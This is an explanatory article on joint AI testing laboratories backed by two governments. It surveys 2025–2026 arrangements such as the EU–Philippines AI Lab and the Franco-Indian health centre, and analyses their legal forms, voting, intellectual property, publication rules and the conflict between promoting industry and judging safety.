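# Joint AI testing laboratories run by two countries: governance, access rules, export controls and responsibility for safety

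## What a joint AI testing laboratory is, and which ones exist

A joint AI testing laboratory is a facility, backed by two governments, where firms and researchers from both countries test artificial intelligence (AI) systems on shared data or shared computers. One of the backers may be a bloc, as when the European Union sets up a laboratory with a single country. Most arrangements with this label or a similar one date from 2025 and 2026. Governments have announced much more than they have published, and no complete rulebook for a two-country laboratory seems to be public. Evidence about how one would work therefore has to come from government agreements, the practices of comparable facilities, and proposals, which do not all deserve equal weight.

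Officials speak of labs, centres, hubs and alliances almost interchangeably, so the name of an arrangement settles little. Four conditions do better:

1. Two governments, or a bloc and a government, back the facility.
2. It admits users from both countries.
3. Those users work on data or computers that the two sides share.
4. They test working AI systems there, as opposed to only studying or building them.

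The first condition excludes private deals. The second excludes facilities where one country's officials do the testing and the other's only read the results. The third, sharing, requires that users from one country get access to something they would lack at home. One side might bring patient records and the other processors, or both might pay for one machine. The fourth condition excludes the most partnerships, because nearly all of them promise research but very few promise to test whether a finished system works.

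The host country is the one where the laboratory is located, and the partner country is the other backer. The operator runs the laboratory day to day and controls its machines and networks. A user is a firm or researcher the operator has admitted to run tests.

### What users test there

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training on a very large body of examples. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without involving the developer, the company that trained it. The developer may therefore prefer to keep the weights on its own machines and let others send requests over a network.

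An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. Software gives the model the task, performs the action specified in the model's output, such as querying a database or sending an email, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help or an agent from taking forbidden actions. The test environment is the set of computers, networks, accounts and data that the system being tested should stay within.

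Agents are harder to test than models that answer questions. Testing a model that answers questions requires questions and a way to mark the answers, while testing an agent requires something for it to act on, such as software, accounts and records realistic enough for the result to be meaningful. Few firms have all of these, and even fewer have them for a foreign country.

### An invented hospital test

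In a hypothetical case, country A hosts a joint laboratory with country B as its partner. A firm from B has built an agent for hospital wards that reads a patient's record, drafts the discharge letter and books follow-up appointments. The firm applies to test the agent at the laboratory on patient records from A, to learn how it performs on patients unlike those in B. The laboratory's computers use chips designed by a US company. A developer in country C trained the model inside the agent, and one of the engineers the firm sends to the laboratory is a citizen of country D.

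Although the team and product are ordinary, a test in one building involves records from A, a firm from B, a model from C, an engineer from D and US chip designs. Each can make the test subject to rules written outside the building.

### Arrangements that resemble a joint laboratory

A joint research programme pays teams in both countries to work on common projects, usually on their own premises. India and Italy plan a 2027 call for such projects, covering AI and high-performance computing among other fields, and have already carried out more than 150 joint projects under an earlier scheme, according to IBC World News' *India and Italy deepen their scientific research ties*. Japan and the United States have each promised $500 million over five years, according to Japan Today's *Japan, U.S. form $1 billion partnership on AI-driven projects*. The University of Leeds' *Professor Subhajit Basu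 plays key mentoring role in using AI* describes a programme that brought British and Indian teams together to develop and test AI uses in health, finance and public services, though seemingly without a standing laboratory.

AI security institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced models, and two of them can form a partnership. Canada and the United Kingdom announced such cooperation in the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. In these partnerships, public employees do the evaluations, and there is no application process for companies such as hospital software makers.

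A regulatory sandbox differs from a joint laboratory in that it is a legal arrangement. A regulator lets firms test a product under supervision, and relaxes some rules or explains beforehand how they apply. The benefit to firms is legal, so a sandbox need not include any computers. It is normally run by the regulator of one country or bloc. A joint laboratory could operate inside a sandbox.

Shared supercomputers come closer to a joint testing laboratory. On 30 October 2026 Canada joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a network with 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories". Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. The network has public backers and shared machines, and can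 have users on both sides of the Atlantic. But those users may train models or simulate the climate, and nothing in the arrangement dedicates the network to testing finished AI systems.

Finally, a company can open a laboratory at a foreign institute. Giesecke+Devrient, a security-technology company from Munich, has opened one with Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. The company pledged $80 million in Canada over five years and a staff of 15, according to Biometric Update's *G+D sets up Montreal AI lab with Mila to strengthen EU-Canada collaboration*. Its first project is to develop tools for detecting anomalies in mobile-phone eSIMs. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the Falcon models, also announced a corporate laboratory at Mila, during a visit by the Canadian prime minister (Zawya, 2025). Although ministers praise these ventures, the company decides who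 works in the laboratory and what they work on.

### The EU-Philippines AI Lab

Of the recent arrangements, the one between the European Union and the Philippines has the clearest claim to be called a joint AI testing laboratory. The Philippine Department of Science and Technology (DOST) and the EU Delegation in Manila formalised the EU–Philippines AI Lab on 22 October 2026, at a business forum in Makati City. According to the Daily Tribune's *P2.85-B EU digital cooperation to support AI* (2026), its purpose is to turn research into practical solutions and to encourage technology transfer, investment and innovation. DOST's secretary, Renato Solidum, told the forum that the country should build AI as a national capacity instead of merely buying it. The EU ambassador, Massimo Santoro, spoke about human skills and keeping talent in the country.

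The newspaper's account doesn't cover which data or machines the laboratory will have, which models it will test, or how a firm gets access. The laboratory is part of €40 million of EU digital cooperation with the Philippines, but that sum covers the whole cooperation. The European External Action Service's *EU-PH Digital Economy Package* lists different figures for that package: €20 million from the EU, €2 million from Finland and €600,000 from France. The two totals may cover different groups of projects, and neither shows how much the laboratory can spend.

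The wider relationship between the EU and the Philippines has a firm legal basis. A partnership and cooperation agreement has been in force since 2018, and on 24 July 2026 the two sides signed a joint statement on an "Enhanced Partnership" that includes digital connectivity and science, as The Brussels Times' *EU and Philippines forge deeper ties amid maritime tensions in Asia* (2026) reported. Nobody appears to have said whether either text governs the laboratory.

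The same partners have previously given more detail about their work on the Copernicus programme, which supplies satellite data for uses such as hazard and crop mapping. The European External Action Service's *European Union at the Philippine Space Week 2026 ‘Navigating Tomorrow’* (2026) names a €10 million EU grant, two Philippine partner agencies and the European Space Agency as the implementing body. The partners have not yet published this much detail about the AI Lab.

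### The Canada-Germany Sovereign Technology Alliance

In the Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025), issued on 8 December, the two countries' digital ministers agreed on a Digital Alliance and on drafting a joint declaration about AI. They signed the declaration in Munich on 14 February 2026 and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance the same day. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), cooperation under the declaration is to focus on secure computing infrastructure, research and its commercial use, and training people. The declaration also lists work with research organisations such as LawZero as a possible area for cooperation. LawZero is a Canadian nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop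 AI that is safe by design.

Several steps have followed, but none has created a joint laboratory. In April, Canadian and Finnish ministers committed to exploring Finland's participation in the alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026). In July, the Canadian and German heads of government opened talks on a broader partnership agreement that would cover AI, with the end of the year as the target (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, *Canada-Germany joint statement*, 2026). On 25 September, their foreign ministers signed an agreement on protecting and exchanging classified information between the two governments and their industries (Infobae, *Canadá y Alemania refuerzan su alianza con un acuerdo sobre información clasificada*, 2026). A joint laboratory that tested AI for defence or cyber security would probably need such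 an agreement before it could share its findings.

The digital ministers met again in Berlin at the start of November and discussed how to build on the alliance and on recent announcements that both countries would invest in LawZero and support Cohere, a Toronto AI company, after its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) also mentions common AI standards, but no joint facility. The meetings brought no new funding terms or deadlines, according to EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026). The money the two governments have announced so far goes to LawZero, which is a nonprofit, and to Cohere.

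It is uncertain how far the AI declaration binds anyone. Declarations of intent are usually political texts. The two countries' earlier *Joint Declaration of Intent between Canada and Germany on Critical Minerals Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2025) states that it is not legally binding and creates no financial commitment. The same is probably true of the AI declaration, but the minerals declaration cannot prove this because it covers a different subject.

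### The UK-Norway statement of intent

The full text of the UK-Norway arrangement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is public. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, signed it on 12 November 2026. They committed to "explore collaboration" in six areas, three of which relate to testing.

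One area is computing, which covers secure commercial hosting of national computing assets and demonstrations of new AI hardware from either country. The second is defence, where the UK's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI are to look for opportunities to develop, test and adopt military AI together. The third is an exchange between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway on testing and evaluation methods, including for cyber security, with the two countries' cyber agencies taking part. The remaining areas are international governance, research policy and combining AI with other technologies such as quantum computing.

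The ministers mention joint testing of systems for use only in the defence item, and a civilian firm would be unlikely to be able to take part. They named no laboratory and no sum of money. They also wrote that the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and that any cooperation depends on each side's laws, policies and available resources.

### Other two-country centres

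Two Indian partnerships have progressed further. One is the Franco-Indian Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Global Health at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), a large teaching hospital in Delhi. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and India's health minister attended its inauguration on 18 February 2026. AIIMS coordinates the centre with Sorbonne University and the Paris Brain Institute. The three signed a letter of intent in September 2025, according to Sorbonne University's *RUSH symposium, India 2026*, and later a memorandum of understanding. The centre will "enable the development and testing of concrete AI applications for healthcare", according to Sorbonne University's *Inauguration of the Franco-Indian Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Global Health* (2026).

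Its first project, One Brain Health, includes AI-supported markers for diagnosing brain disorders and cheaper, AI-assisted brain scans from low-field MRI machines. The Paris Brain Institute's *Inauguration of the Franco-Indian Center for AI* (2026) also mentions Neuroclues, a French start-up that one of the institute's scientists presented at the event. The start-up's product checks eye movements for signs of neurodegenerative disease. This closely resembles the hospital case above, but neither institution gives a budget, describes shared computers or explains how an outside firm could run a test.

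India and the United Kingdom have committed an initial £24 million over four years to their Connectivity and Innovation Centre, which works on telecommunications, including mobile networks with AI built in. The money will pay for applied research, partnerships between universities and industry, and joint testbeds, according to the UK government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre*. The British funders include two parts of the national research agency, according to UKRI's *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India*. India's telecommunications department is the partner. In the UK government's *India-UK joint statement* (2025), the prime ministers also welcomed a separate Joint Centre for AI, covering health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology.

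A project in Uzbekistan is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the country's digital ministry and Seoul National University signed a memorandum that includes plans for an AI institute at New Uzbekistan University and leaves the details to later written agreements, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan, Seoul National University agree to develop AI Institute*. The European Future AI Lab is a larger plan, with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, but it involves several European countries and is meant to work on frontier models.

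| Arrangement | What the two sides share | Money | Legal text | Status in November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–Philippines AI Lab | People and research results as an aim; no details on data, machines or models | No budget of its own in public; part of €40m for digital cooperation | No founding text in public; general cooperation agreement since 2018 | Formal launch on 22 October 2026 | Daily Tribune; The Brussels Times |
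| Canada–Germany Sovereign Technology Alliance | People, research and computing as aims; no common machine or dataset | Support for LawZero and Cohere; no laboratory budget | Joint declaration of intent, February 2026 | Ministers still discussing next steps | Government of Canada; Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| UK–Norway | Testing methods and knowledge of models' risks; computing and defence tests under exploration | None | Statement of intent without legal force | Signature on 12 November 2026 | Cabinet Office |
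| Franco-Indian health centre | People and study populations; AI applications for joint tests; no details on computers | No figure | Memorandum between three institutions | Inauguration on 18 February 2026; first project chosen | Sorbonne University; Paris Brain Institute |
| India–UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre | People, research and joint testbeds | £24m over four years | Part of the two countries' Technology Security Initiative | Funding committed; centre established | UK government; UK government |
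| Uzbekistan–Seoul National University institute | Students, staff, research and academic materials as aims | No figure | Memorandum of understanding | Announcement only | Trend |

On this evidence, no case clearly meets all four conditions. The India–UK connectivity centre comes nearest. It has two public funders, participants from both countries and a promise of joint testbeds, but it is unclear whether users will test AI systems there or telephone networks that contain some AI. The Franco-Indian centre is stronger on the fourth condition and weaker on the third, since its partners stress the diversity of the patients they study but do not explain whose records a visiting team could use, or on what machines. Its public backing is also mostly political, because institutions rather than governments concluded the memorandum. The EU–Philippines AI Lab meets the first condition and may later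 meet the others. The Canadian-German and British-Norwegian texts are frameworks under which someone could later set up a laboratory.

### Why governments want them

Access to data is the most persuasive reason for a joint laboratory. A medical system that performs well on French patients may do worse on Indian ones, and finding out requires testing it on Indian patients. The Paris Brain Institute makes this argument for its Delhi centre, calling the diversity of the populations essential for robust algorithms. Poorer countries are also short of data at home. DOST-ASTI's *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026) lists limited data and fragmented infrastructure among the gaps that the Philippines' own new AI centre should close. The concern is widespread. Daws's *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* (2026) reports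 that the countries have endorsed an agenda for AI in government science that covers access to data and computing.

Computers are also expensive. Canada is spending $890 million on a programme for a public AI supercomputer and still wanted a share of Europe's. BetaKit reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the result as "access to a compute power no one can build alone".

Governments also hope these laboratories will increase trade. The EU and the Philippines list technology transfer and investment among the aims of their laboratory. Testing a product on local records with local clinicians can help a firm enter a foreign market, because a hospital is more likely to buy a product that has been tried on patients like its own. A hospital's interest does not determine how much weight the regulator will give the test.

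The last motive, perhaps the most prominent in 2026, is to depend less on others. Macron called in Delhi for India and France to build "their own trusted AI systems", as NDTV (2026) reported. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has cited the US blocking of two models from the American developer Anthropic as a warning against relying on a few US providers, according to Biometric Update. A joint testing laboratory only partly addresses this concern. It can let two countries judge a system for themselves but does not provide the system, so in the hospital case the chips and the model would still come from outside.

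### Whether a contract would do as well

The main doubt about joint laboratories is that a national facility with ordinary contracts for foreign users might achieve the same at less cost. Recent cases give this doubt some support. Canadians will get to use JUPITER because their government joined an existing network, and Solomon has indicated that Canada's future machine could join it too. Giesecke+Devrient reached Mila's researchers through a partnership with the institute. The Philippines launched its national AI centre eight months before its joint laboratory with the EU, and European firms could in principle test at the centre on terms it sets. A joint laboratory also needs a second set of managers and has to satisfy two governments.

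The best reply is that a contract binds only those who sign it. It cannot change who may lawfully see a patient's record, exempt a user from needing an export licence, or oblige a regulator to accept a result. Governments can do some of these things, and doing them once for a whole laboratory would save a small firm from arranging each one itself. This seems right to us, but it supports only a laboratory whose founders make such changes in a legally binding text. None of the arrangements above has publicly done this yet, and the British and Norwegian ministers expressly declined to create any obligations. The firm from country B can already ask a hospital in A for a contract, but its lawyers would then have to deal with the records, the model, the chips and the engineer from D. They would have to do the same work if a joint laboratory rested only on a statement of intent.

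## Legal form, votes and ownership of results

The hospital firm from country B will probably want a written promise that the laboratory will keep the firm's code secret. Only a legal person can make that promise and be held liable for breaking it. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can own things, employ people, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Some joint laboratories would be legal persons. Others would only be a name for cooperation between existing institutions, and the firm would have to sign with one of those institutions. A laboratory's legal status is separate from whether the two governments have bound themselves to anything, so it can be a registered company even if neither government owes it or its users anything.

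### Memoranda and technical arrangements

The loosest form is a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do and usually has no legal force. Both governments and research institutes sign these. In July 2026 the heads of research at Toronto's Vector Institute and South Korea's National AI Research Lab signed one that covers researcher exchanges, joint projects and shared knowledge, according to the Vector Institute (2026). A memorandum like this normally creates no new organisation, so each institute keeps its own staff and machines, and an outside firm would need a contract with one of them.

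A technical arrangement is a working-level text under a broader agreement that two governments already have. The French and Singaporean defence ministries used one in 2023 to create a joint AI research laboratory in Singapore, under an agreement called SAFARI (Singapore and France Advanced Research Initiative). Researchers from both countries propose and carry out projects there. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator's *Singapore and France Defence Ministries to Establish First Joint R&D Lab* (2026) lists video monitoring, analysis of geographical data and software that extracts and summarises information for reports as possible subjects. The arrangement does not seem to be public, so it is unclear who employs the researchers or who owns a program they write together. Ordinarily one of the ministries, or an agency under it, would own the equipment and sign the contracts. A technical arrangement has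 an advantage over a bare memorandum because the broader agreement may already have settled matters such as secrecy and ownership for every project under it.

The United States and Japan have several such layers of agreement. Their 1988 science and technology agreement is a "legally binding framework", according to the US announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. In October 2025 they added a memorandum on AI, quantum technology and other fields, which mentions the 1988 agreement as background (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2025). Cole Donovan, a former US science official now at the Federation of American Scientists, told the American Institute of Physics' news service that the technology memoranda the US signed in this period do not bind the countries.

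The billion-dollar partnership under the Genesis Mission, the US programme for using AI in science, followed in June 2026. The US Department of Energy and Japan's ministries of science and industry lead the projects, according to Japan Today. By October they had launched 11 joint teams from 12 US national laboratories, one other US research facility and 12 Japanese institutions, the news agency IANS reported. The teams work on subjects such as fusion, new materials and automated laboratories. The partnership does not seem to be a separate legal entity, so a Japanese firm that wanted to sue over a broken machine in Tennessee would presumably have to sue whoever runs the machine.

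### Units inside a host institution

A joint laboratory can also be a department of a university or national institute. The host institution owns the machines, hires the staff, signs agreements with users and defends any lawsuits, while the partner sends money and people under a contract. The Global AI Frontier Lab in Brooklyn, which opened in 2024, broadly has this form. New York University hosts it and South Korea's science ministry supports it.

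This is quick to set up because the university already has a payroll, insurance and lawyers. But the partner's rights depend on the contract, and a private university cannot commit the United States to anything. According to AIP, the US and South Korea extended their formal science agreement for ten years in 2023, but it is unclear whether the Brooklyn laboratory relies on it. The university and the ministry do not seem to have published their own agreement. The laboratory would not meet the first condition for a joint laboratory, even with international staff, because only one government clearly backs it.

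### Companies and European consortia

Two governments can instead found a company or a non-profit association, usually under the law of the host country. The new body can own equipment, hire staff, sign contracts and be sued. The governments normally risk only what they have put in. But the new body cannot bind them. If country A has to change a rule on patient records for the laboratory to work, its government must promise the change in a separate agreement or its parliament must pass a law.

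The European Union has three forms of its own, all of them legal persons:

- A joint undertaking is a body that the EU sets up to run part of its research programme, under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The supercomputer network that Canada joined in October is one.
- A European research infrastructure consortium (ERIC) runs a research facility for its member countries. It needs at least one EU member state and two other countries that are either members of the EU or associated with its research programme.
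- A European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC) runs a shared digital project, and needs at least three EU member states.

The European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) and the EU joint undertaking do not suit two countries acting alone. France and India, for example, could not found an ERIC or an EDIC by themselves, and only the EU can create a joint undertaking. A partner outside Europe would more likely join an existing body than found one.

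A joint undertaking is also limited by the regulation that created it. When the EU wanted the supercomputer network to take on "AI gigafactories", which are much larger computing centres, the existing regulation did not fully allow for them, and a Council of the EU document called for a targeted amendment. The founders of a joint laboratory would have the same problem if they wrote "medical AI" into its purpose and later wanted to test agents for banks. They could write the purpose more broadly, but a vague purpose makes it harder for a partner to object when the laboratory moves away from its original work.

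The European Future AI Lab, officially called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), has the most detailed plan of any recent case. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it on 2 December 2026. It is for long-term research into new kinds of AI, but its design would also work for a two-country testing laboratory. The states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) to pool their computing time. A separate non-profit European company, with the EDIC as its shareholder, will recruit researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* also describes two bodies, one for the computing and one for the laboratory.

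This split lets the governments keep control of public machines through a body made for that purpose, while the company can hire and sign contracts without asking seven governments each time. The drawback is that a government that dislikes a company decision must first persuade the other members of the EDIC, and the EDIC must then act as shareholder.

The funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. The founders have since announced their first resources, but each state still has to set its exact commitment, according to Paperjam's *IA*. An advisory committee will help choose the management, the first research topics and the rules for dividing public computing time. Operations should start in the second quarter of 2027.

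### Treaty organisations

The most binding form is an international organisation that states create by treaty. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model. It owns its accelerators, employs its own staff and signs its own contracts, but like most such organisations it is immune from many lawsuits in national courts. Because a treaty binds the states themselves, it could oblige country A to admit engineers from country B, or both countries' regulators to consider the laboratory's results. However, parliaments often have to approve treaties, which can take years, and an AI product may be obsolete by then.

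CERN is a popular comparison in AI policy, even for plans that would use a different legal form. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a large European AI laboratory set up as a joint undertaking. CFG commissioned a legal comparison from The Good Lobby, a non-profit, which found that a joint undertaking would be a natural fit. The full report, which has the same title, describes this finding as preliminary in its contents list.

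| Form | Can it own equipment, hire and sign contracts? | Can users sue it? | Does it bind the two states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | No; the signatories do so separately | No, only the signatories | Usually not |
| Technical arrangement | No; a ministry or agency does so | No, only the body that signed with them | Only as far as the arrangement or the agreement above it is binding |
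| Unit in a host institution | Through the host | Through the host | No |
| Company or non-profit with two owners | Yes | Yes | Only through a separate agreement |
| Joint undertaking | Yes | Yes | EU law binds member states; an outside partner needs an agreement |
| ERIC or EDIC | Yes | Yes | Members have duties under its statutes |
| Treaty organisation | Yes | Often not, because of immunity | Yes, on the matters in the treaty |

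Most two-country laboratories would probably do best as a company or a unit in a host institution, with a short binding agreement between the governments. The company or institution can deal with users from the start, and the agreement can cover the few commitments that only governments can make. A treaty organisation would make sense for a laboratory on CERN's scale, but none of those in the table of current arrangements has that much funding.

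### Votes when the money is split 60/40

Suppose country A pays 60% of the laboratory's costs and country B pays 40%. They could vote by share, with 60 votes for A and 40 for B, or have one vote each. With only two members, voting by share cannot give B somewhat less influence than A, because A decides alone if a simple majority is enough, and both must agree if a decision needs more than 60 votes.

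If a proposal needs more than 50 votes, A can pass it with its own 60, and B's 40 never affect the result. If it needs two-thirds, nothing passes without both countries, so B has the same power as A although it pays less. Any other threshold has one of these two effects, so none gives B 40% of the influence. Shares matter more in a body like the EFAI consortium, because seven countries can form different majorities.

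In a laboratory run by two countries, equal votes let either country block any decision. CERN's member states also have one vote each in its council, even though they pay very different amounts, but CERN has more than twenty members, so one state rarely blocks a decision.

The voting rule alone may not settle a dispute over closing a project. Suppose the hospital agent has twice booked appointments for the wrong patient. A wants to close the project because the records are A's, while B wants its firm to repair the agent and continue. If the countries vote by share with a simple majority, A closes the project. If they have equal votes, the vote is tied, and the outcome depends on a rule that few people will have thought about when they founded the laboratory. The project stays open if it runs until the board votes to close it, but ends at the next renewal if it needs new approval each year.

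If the positions are reversed, A wants to continue the project and B wants to close it because the agent has exposed a secret belonging to another firm from B. A wins again under voting by share, and B can protect its firm only if another rule allows it.

To deal with deadlocks, founders can list a few decisions that always need both countries' agreement, such as changing the budget or admitting a third country, and leave the rest to a majority. They can also give the chair a casting vote, but if the chair rotates, the country holding it would win each deadlock. For routine matters, it is better to give the casting vote to an independent board member whom both countries accept. For closing a project, the most sensible default seems to be that either country may pause it for a fixed period, after which an independent expert decides whether it may continue. A country could use the pause to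 delay a competitor of its own firms, so the pause should be short and the country should have to give written reasons.

Voting by share is also difficult because the shares are hard to measure when a laboratory receives machine time, data and staff as well as money. EFAI's private founders, who include the US chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to offer 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, for five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). That is roughly what 11,400 chips would supply running continuously.

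If EFAI allocated votes in proportion to contributions, which nobody has proposed, control would depend on the price assigned to an hour. At €1 an hour, the countries' 500 million hours would be worth €500 million, or 38% of the total. At €2, they would be worth €1 billion, or 56%. Libnanews describes the private contribution as a mix of funding, computing time and engineering help, but the breakdown is not public.

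*Japan Science And Technology Agreement (1988)* defines fairness more broadly, calling for the US and Japan to share costs in view of their "respective risks, benefits and management shares". A country that provides patient records takes a risk that its financial share does not measure. This is a good reason to give it a veto over the use of those records, whatever it pays.

### Who owns inventions, datasets and test methods

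The 1988 agreement follows the usual legal distinction between what each side brings to a project and what the sides create together. It calls for "equitable distribution" of intellectual property rights from the collaboration and adequate protection of rights that a party brings in. The word "equitable" leaves most of the details to later texts. The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV's *Nhật Bản* reported that the two governments signed a protocol on 2 October 2026 amending the agreement's annex on intellectual property. IANS also reported revised protections, but neither outlet explained what changed.

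National laws on jointly owned patents differ. If two parties own a US patent together, each may normally use it and license it without the other's consent and without sharing the income. In Japan, a co-owner needs the other's consent to grant a licence. A contract that merely calls an invention "jointly owned" can therefore give the parties different rights in each country. The contract should state who may use the invention, who may license it and who pays for the patents.

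In the hospital test, an engineer from the firm and an employee of the laboratory might together find a way to make the agent check for drug allergies before it drafts a letter. The firm will want to own that improvement and has a good case, because the improvement is of little use without the product. The laboratory will want to test other firms' agents for the same fault. A licence can give it the right it needs without making it an owner.

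Datasets are harder to fit into ordinary property law. A test produces logs of everything the agent did, and clinicians may add notes on which letters were wrong. Copyright does not normally protect plain facts. EU law gives the makers of some databases a special right if they invested substantially in them, but the US has no equivalent. The laboratory therefore needs a contract on who may keep, reuse or pass on the logs. The contract should treat the underlying patient records separately, since a clinician's work on a record does not give the laboratory a right to it.

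The laboratory should own its test methods, or hold them for both countries. These methods include the questions or tasks, the marking rules and the correct answers, and part of their value comes from secrecy. If a developer obtained the tasks, it could train its next model on them, and a hospital could then learn very little from a better score. A user that owned a test could also deny competitors access to it. The laboratory can publish a description of each method with a few sample tasks and keep the rest private. Outsiders would have to trust the laboratory somewhat more, but they could still judge whether it had tested something relevant.

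### The right to publish

Firms that do badly in a test will usually prefer to keep the result private. Suppose ten firms test hospital agents and each can forbid publication of its results. If only the four with good results agree to publish, readers will see four successes in four tests and get a false picture of the products, even if every report is accurate.

A firm can have legitimate reasons to delay publication of a test report. In Europe, an inventor who publishes an invention before applying for a patent generally loses the chance to patent it, while US law gives inventors a year to apply. A report might also contain trade secrets, or describe a weakness that a criminal could use before the firm has repaired it. A fixed delay of perhaps two or three months, and a right to ask for the removal of secrets, would deal with most of these problems without letting the firm suppress its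 score.

Existing institutions differ considerably in how openly they share results. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. The 1988 US-Japan agreement calls for the widest possible dissemination, subject to national laws, including those on security. The Franco-Singaporean laboratory works for two defence ministries and will presumably publish less. EFAI's founders have promised open science and also hope that researchers will start companies from the results. According to Libnanews, they have not yet decided on licences for results, models or model weights. Without those licences, open science is a weak commitment, because an institute could publish a paper about a model without releasing the model.

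### Disputes and departure

Disputes with users and disputes between the two governments need different procedures. A contract with a user can name the law that applies and the court or arbitrator that will decide any dispute. Arbitration has an advantage across borders because most countries have joined a convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitral awards. Governments mostly prefer to settle their disputes through talks. The US and Japan, for example, have a joint committee under their science agreement, and were preparing its next meeting in October 2026, VOV reported. If governments have signed only a non-binding memorandum, talks are usually their only option. Under CERN's convention, disputes between member states go to the International Court of Justice if the states cannot settle them otherwise.

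Departure is the more likely problem, since a new government can lose interest in its predecessor's projects. Under a memorandum there is little to divide, because each side owns what it brought. A jointly bought machine is harder to divide. Suppose the laboratory bought a €50 million computer, with €30 million from A and €20 million from B, and writes off its value evenly over five years. If B leaves after two years, the computer's book value is €30 million and B's 40% share is €12 million, but a buyer might pay much less. Without a rule in the founding agreement, B would have to ask for its money from A, which already has the computer on its territory.

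Data and test methods cannot be divided in the same way. The laboratory can delete B's records, but it cannot remove what its staff have learned from them, and scores from earlier tests will still depend on those records. Secret test tasks pose a greater problem, because both countries may hold copies after the separation and a leak by either would harm both. The agreement should therefore set out which data the laboratory deletes, who keeps the test methods and how long the duty of secrecy lasts. It should also require enough notice for users to finish tests they have started.

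Exit terms also affect how much influence B has over decisions. If B can leave cheaply and take its data, A has a reason to listen to B even if A can win every vote. B's 40% share gives it hardly any bargaining power if it would lose its money and records by leaving.

An agreement can also expire. In July 2024 the US and Japan extended their science agreement by only 18 months, according to AIP. They signed another extension on 16 January 2026, which took effect four days later, according to a list of international agreements from Public Citizen (2026). The October protocol extended the agreement indefinitely. The length of an agreement affects equipment planning, since few institutions would buy a computer with a five-year life on the basis of an 18-month agreement. An indefinite agreement does not need to be renewed, though a party can still end it if its terms allow termination by notice.

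### Whether a promoter of industry should judge safety

Governments found joint laboratories partly to help firms sell products. Some will also want to use the results as evidence that a product is safe. The argument against letting one body do both has four premises:

1. A laboratory that exists to promote industry needs successes to show its funders, such as more users, new investment and products on the market.
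2. An honest judge of safety will sometimes have to stop a test or publish a bad result, which makes those successes rarer.
3. People whose institution benefits from one answer tend to lean towards it when the evidence is unclear, even if they are honest.
4. Outsiders cannot easily detect this, because much of the evidence from a test is confidential.

If all four are true, a safety verdict from a promotional laboratory is less trustworthy than the same verdict from an independent body, and regulators should not rely on it alone.

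The first premise fits the stated aims of the EU–Philippines laboratory, which include technology transfer and investment, but it is weaker for a laboratory that does only research. The think tank CFG argues in *Frontier AI Initiative* that a non-profit European laboratory would escape the commercial pressure to "release or perish". Non-profit status could plausibly remove that pressure, but it would not remove political pressure from a minister who has publicly opened the laboratory and wants good news from it.

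Unsafe products damage an industry in the long run, which could be an objection to the second premise. But the benefit of a strict test goes to the whole industry over many years, while the loss of a customer appears in this year's report. The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the hardest to measure. It seems especially likely to hold for AI agents, since testers have to decide what counts as a serious error and how many errors are too many. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the publication rules. A laboratory that published every score and let outside experts inspect the logs would leave less room for hidden leniency.

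The US Congress accepted an argument of this kind in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. But a regulator that no longer promotes an industry can still be too close to it if it needs the industry's experts. Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties in 1996, but the agency still relied heavily on Boeing's own employees when it certified the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

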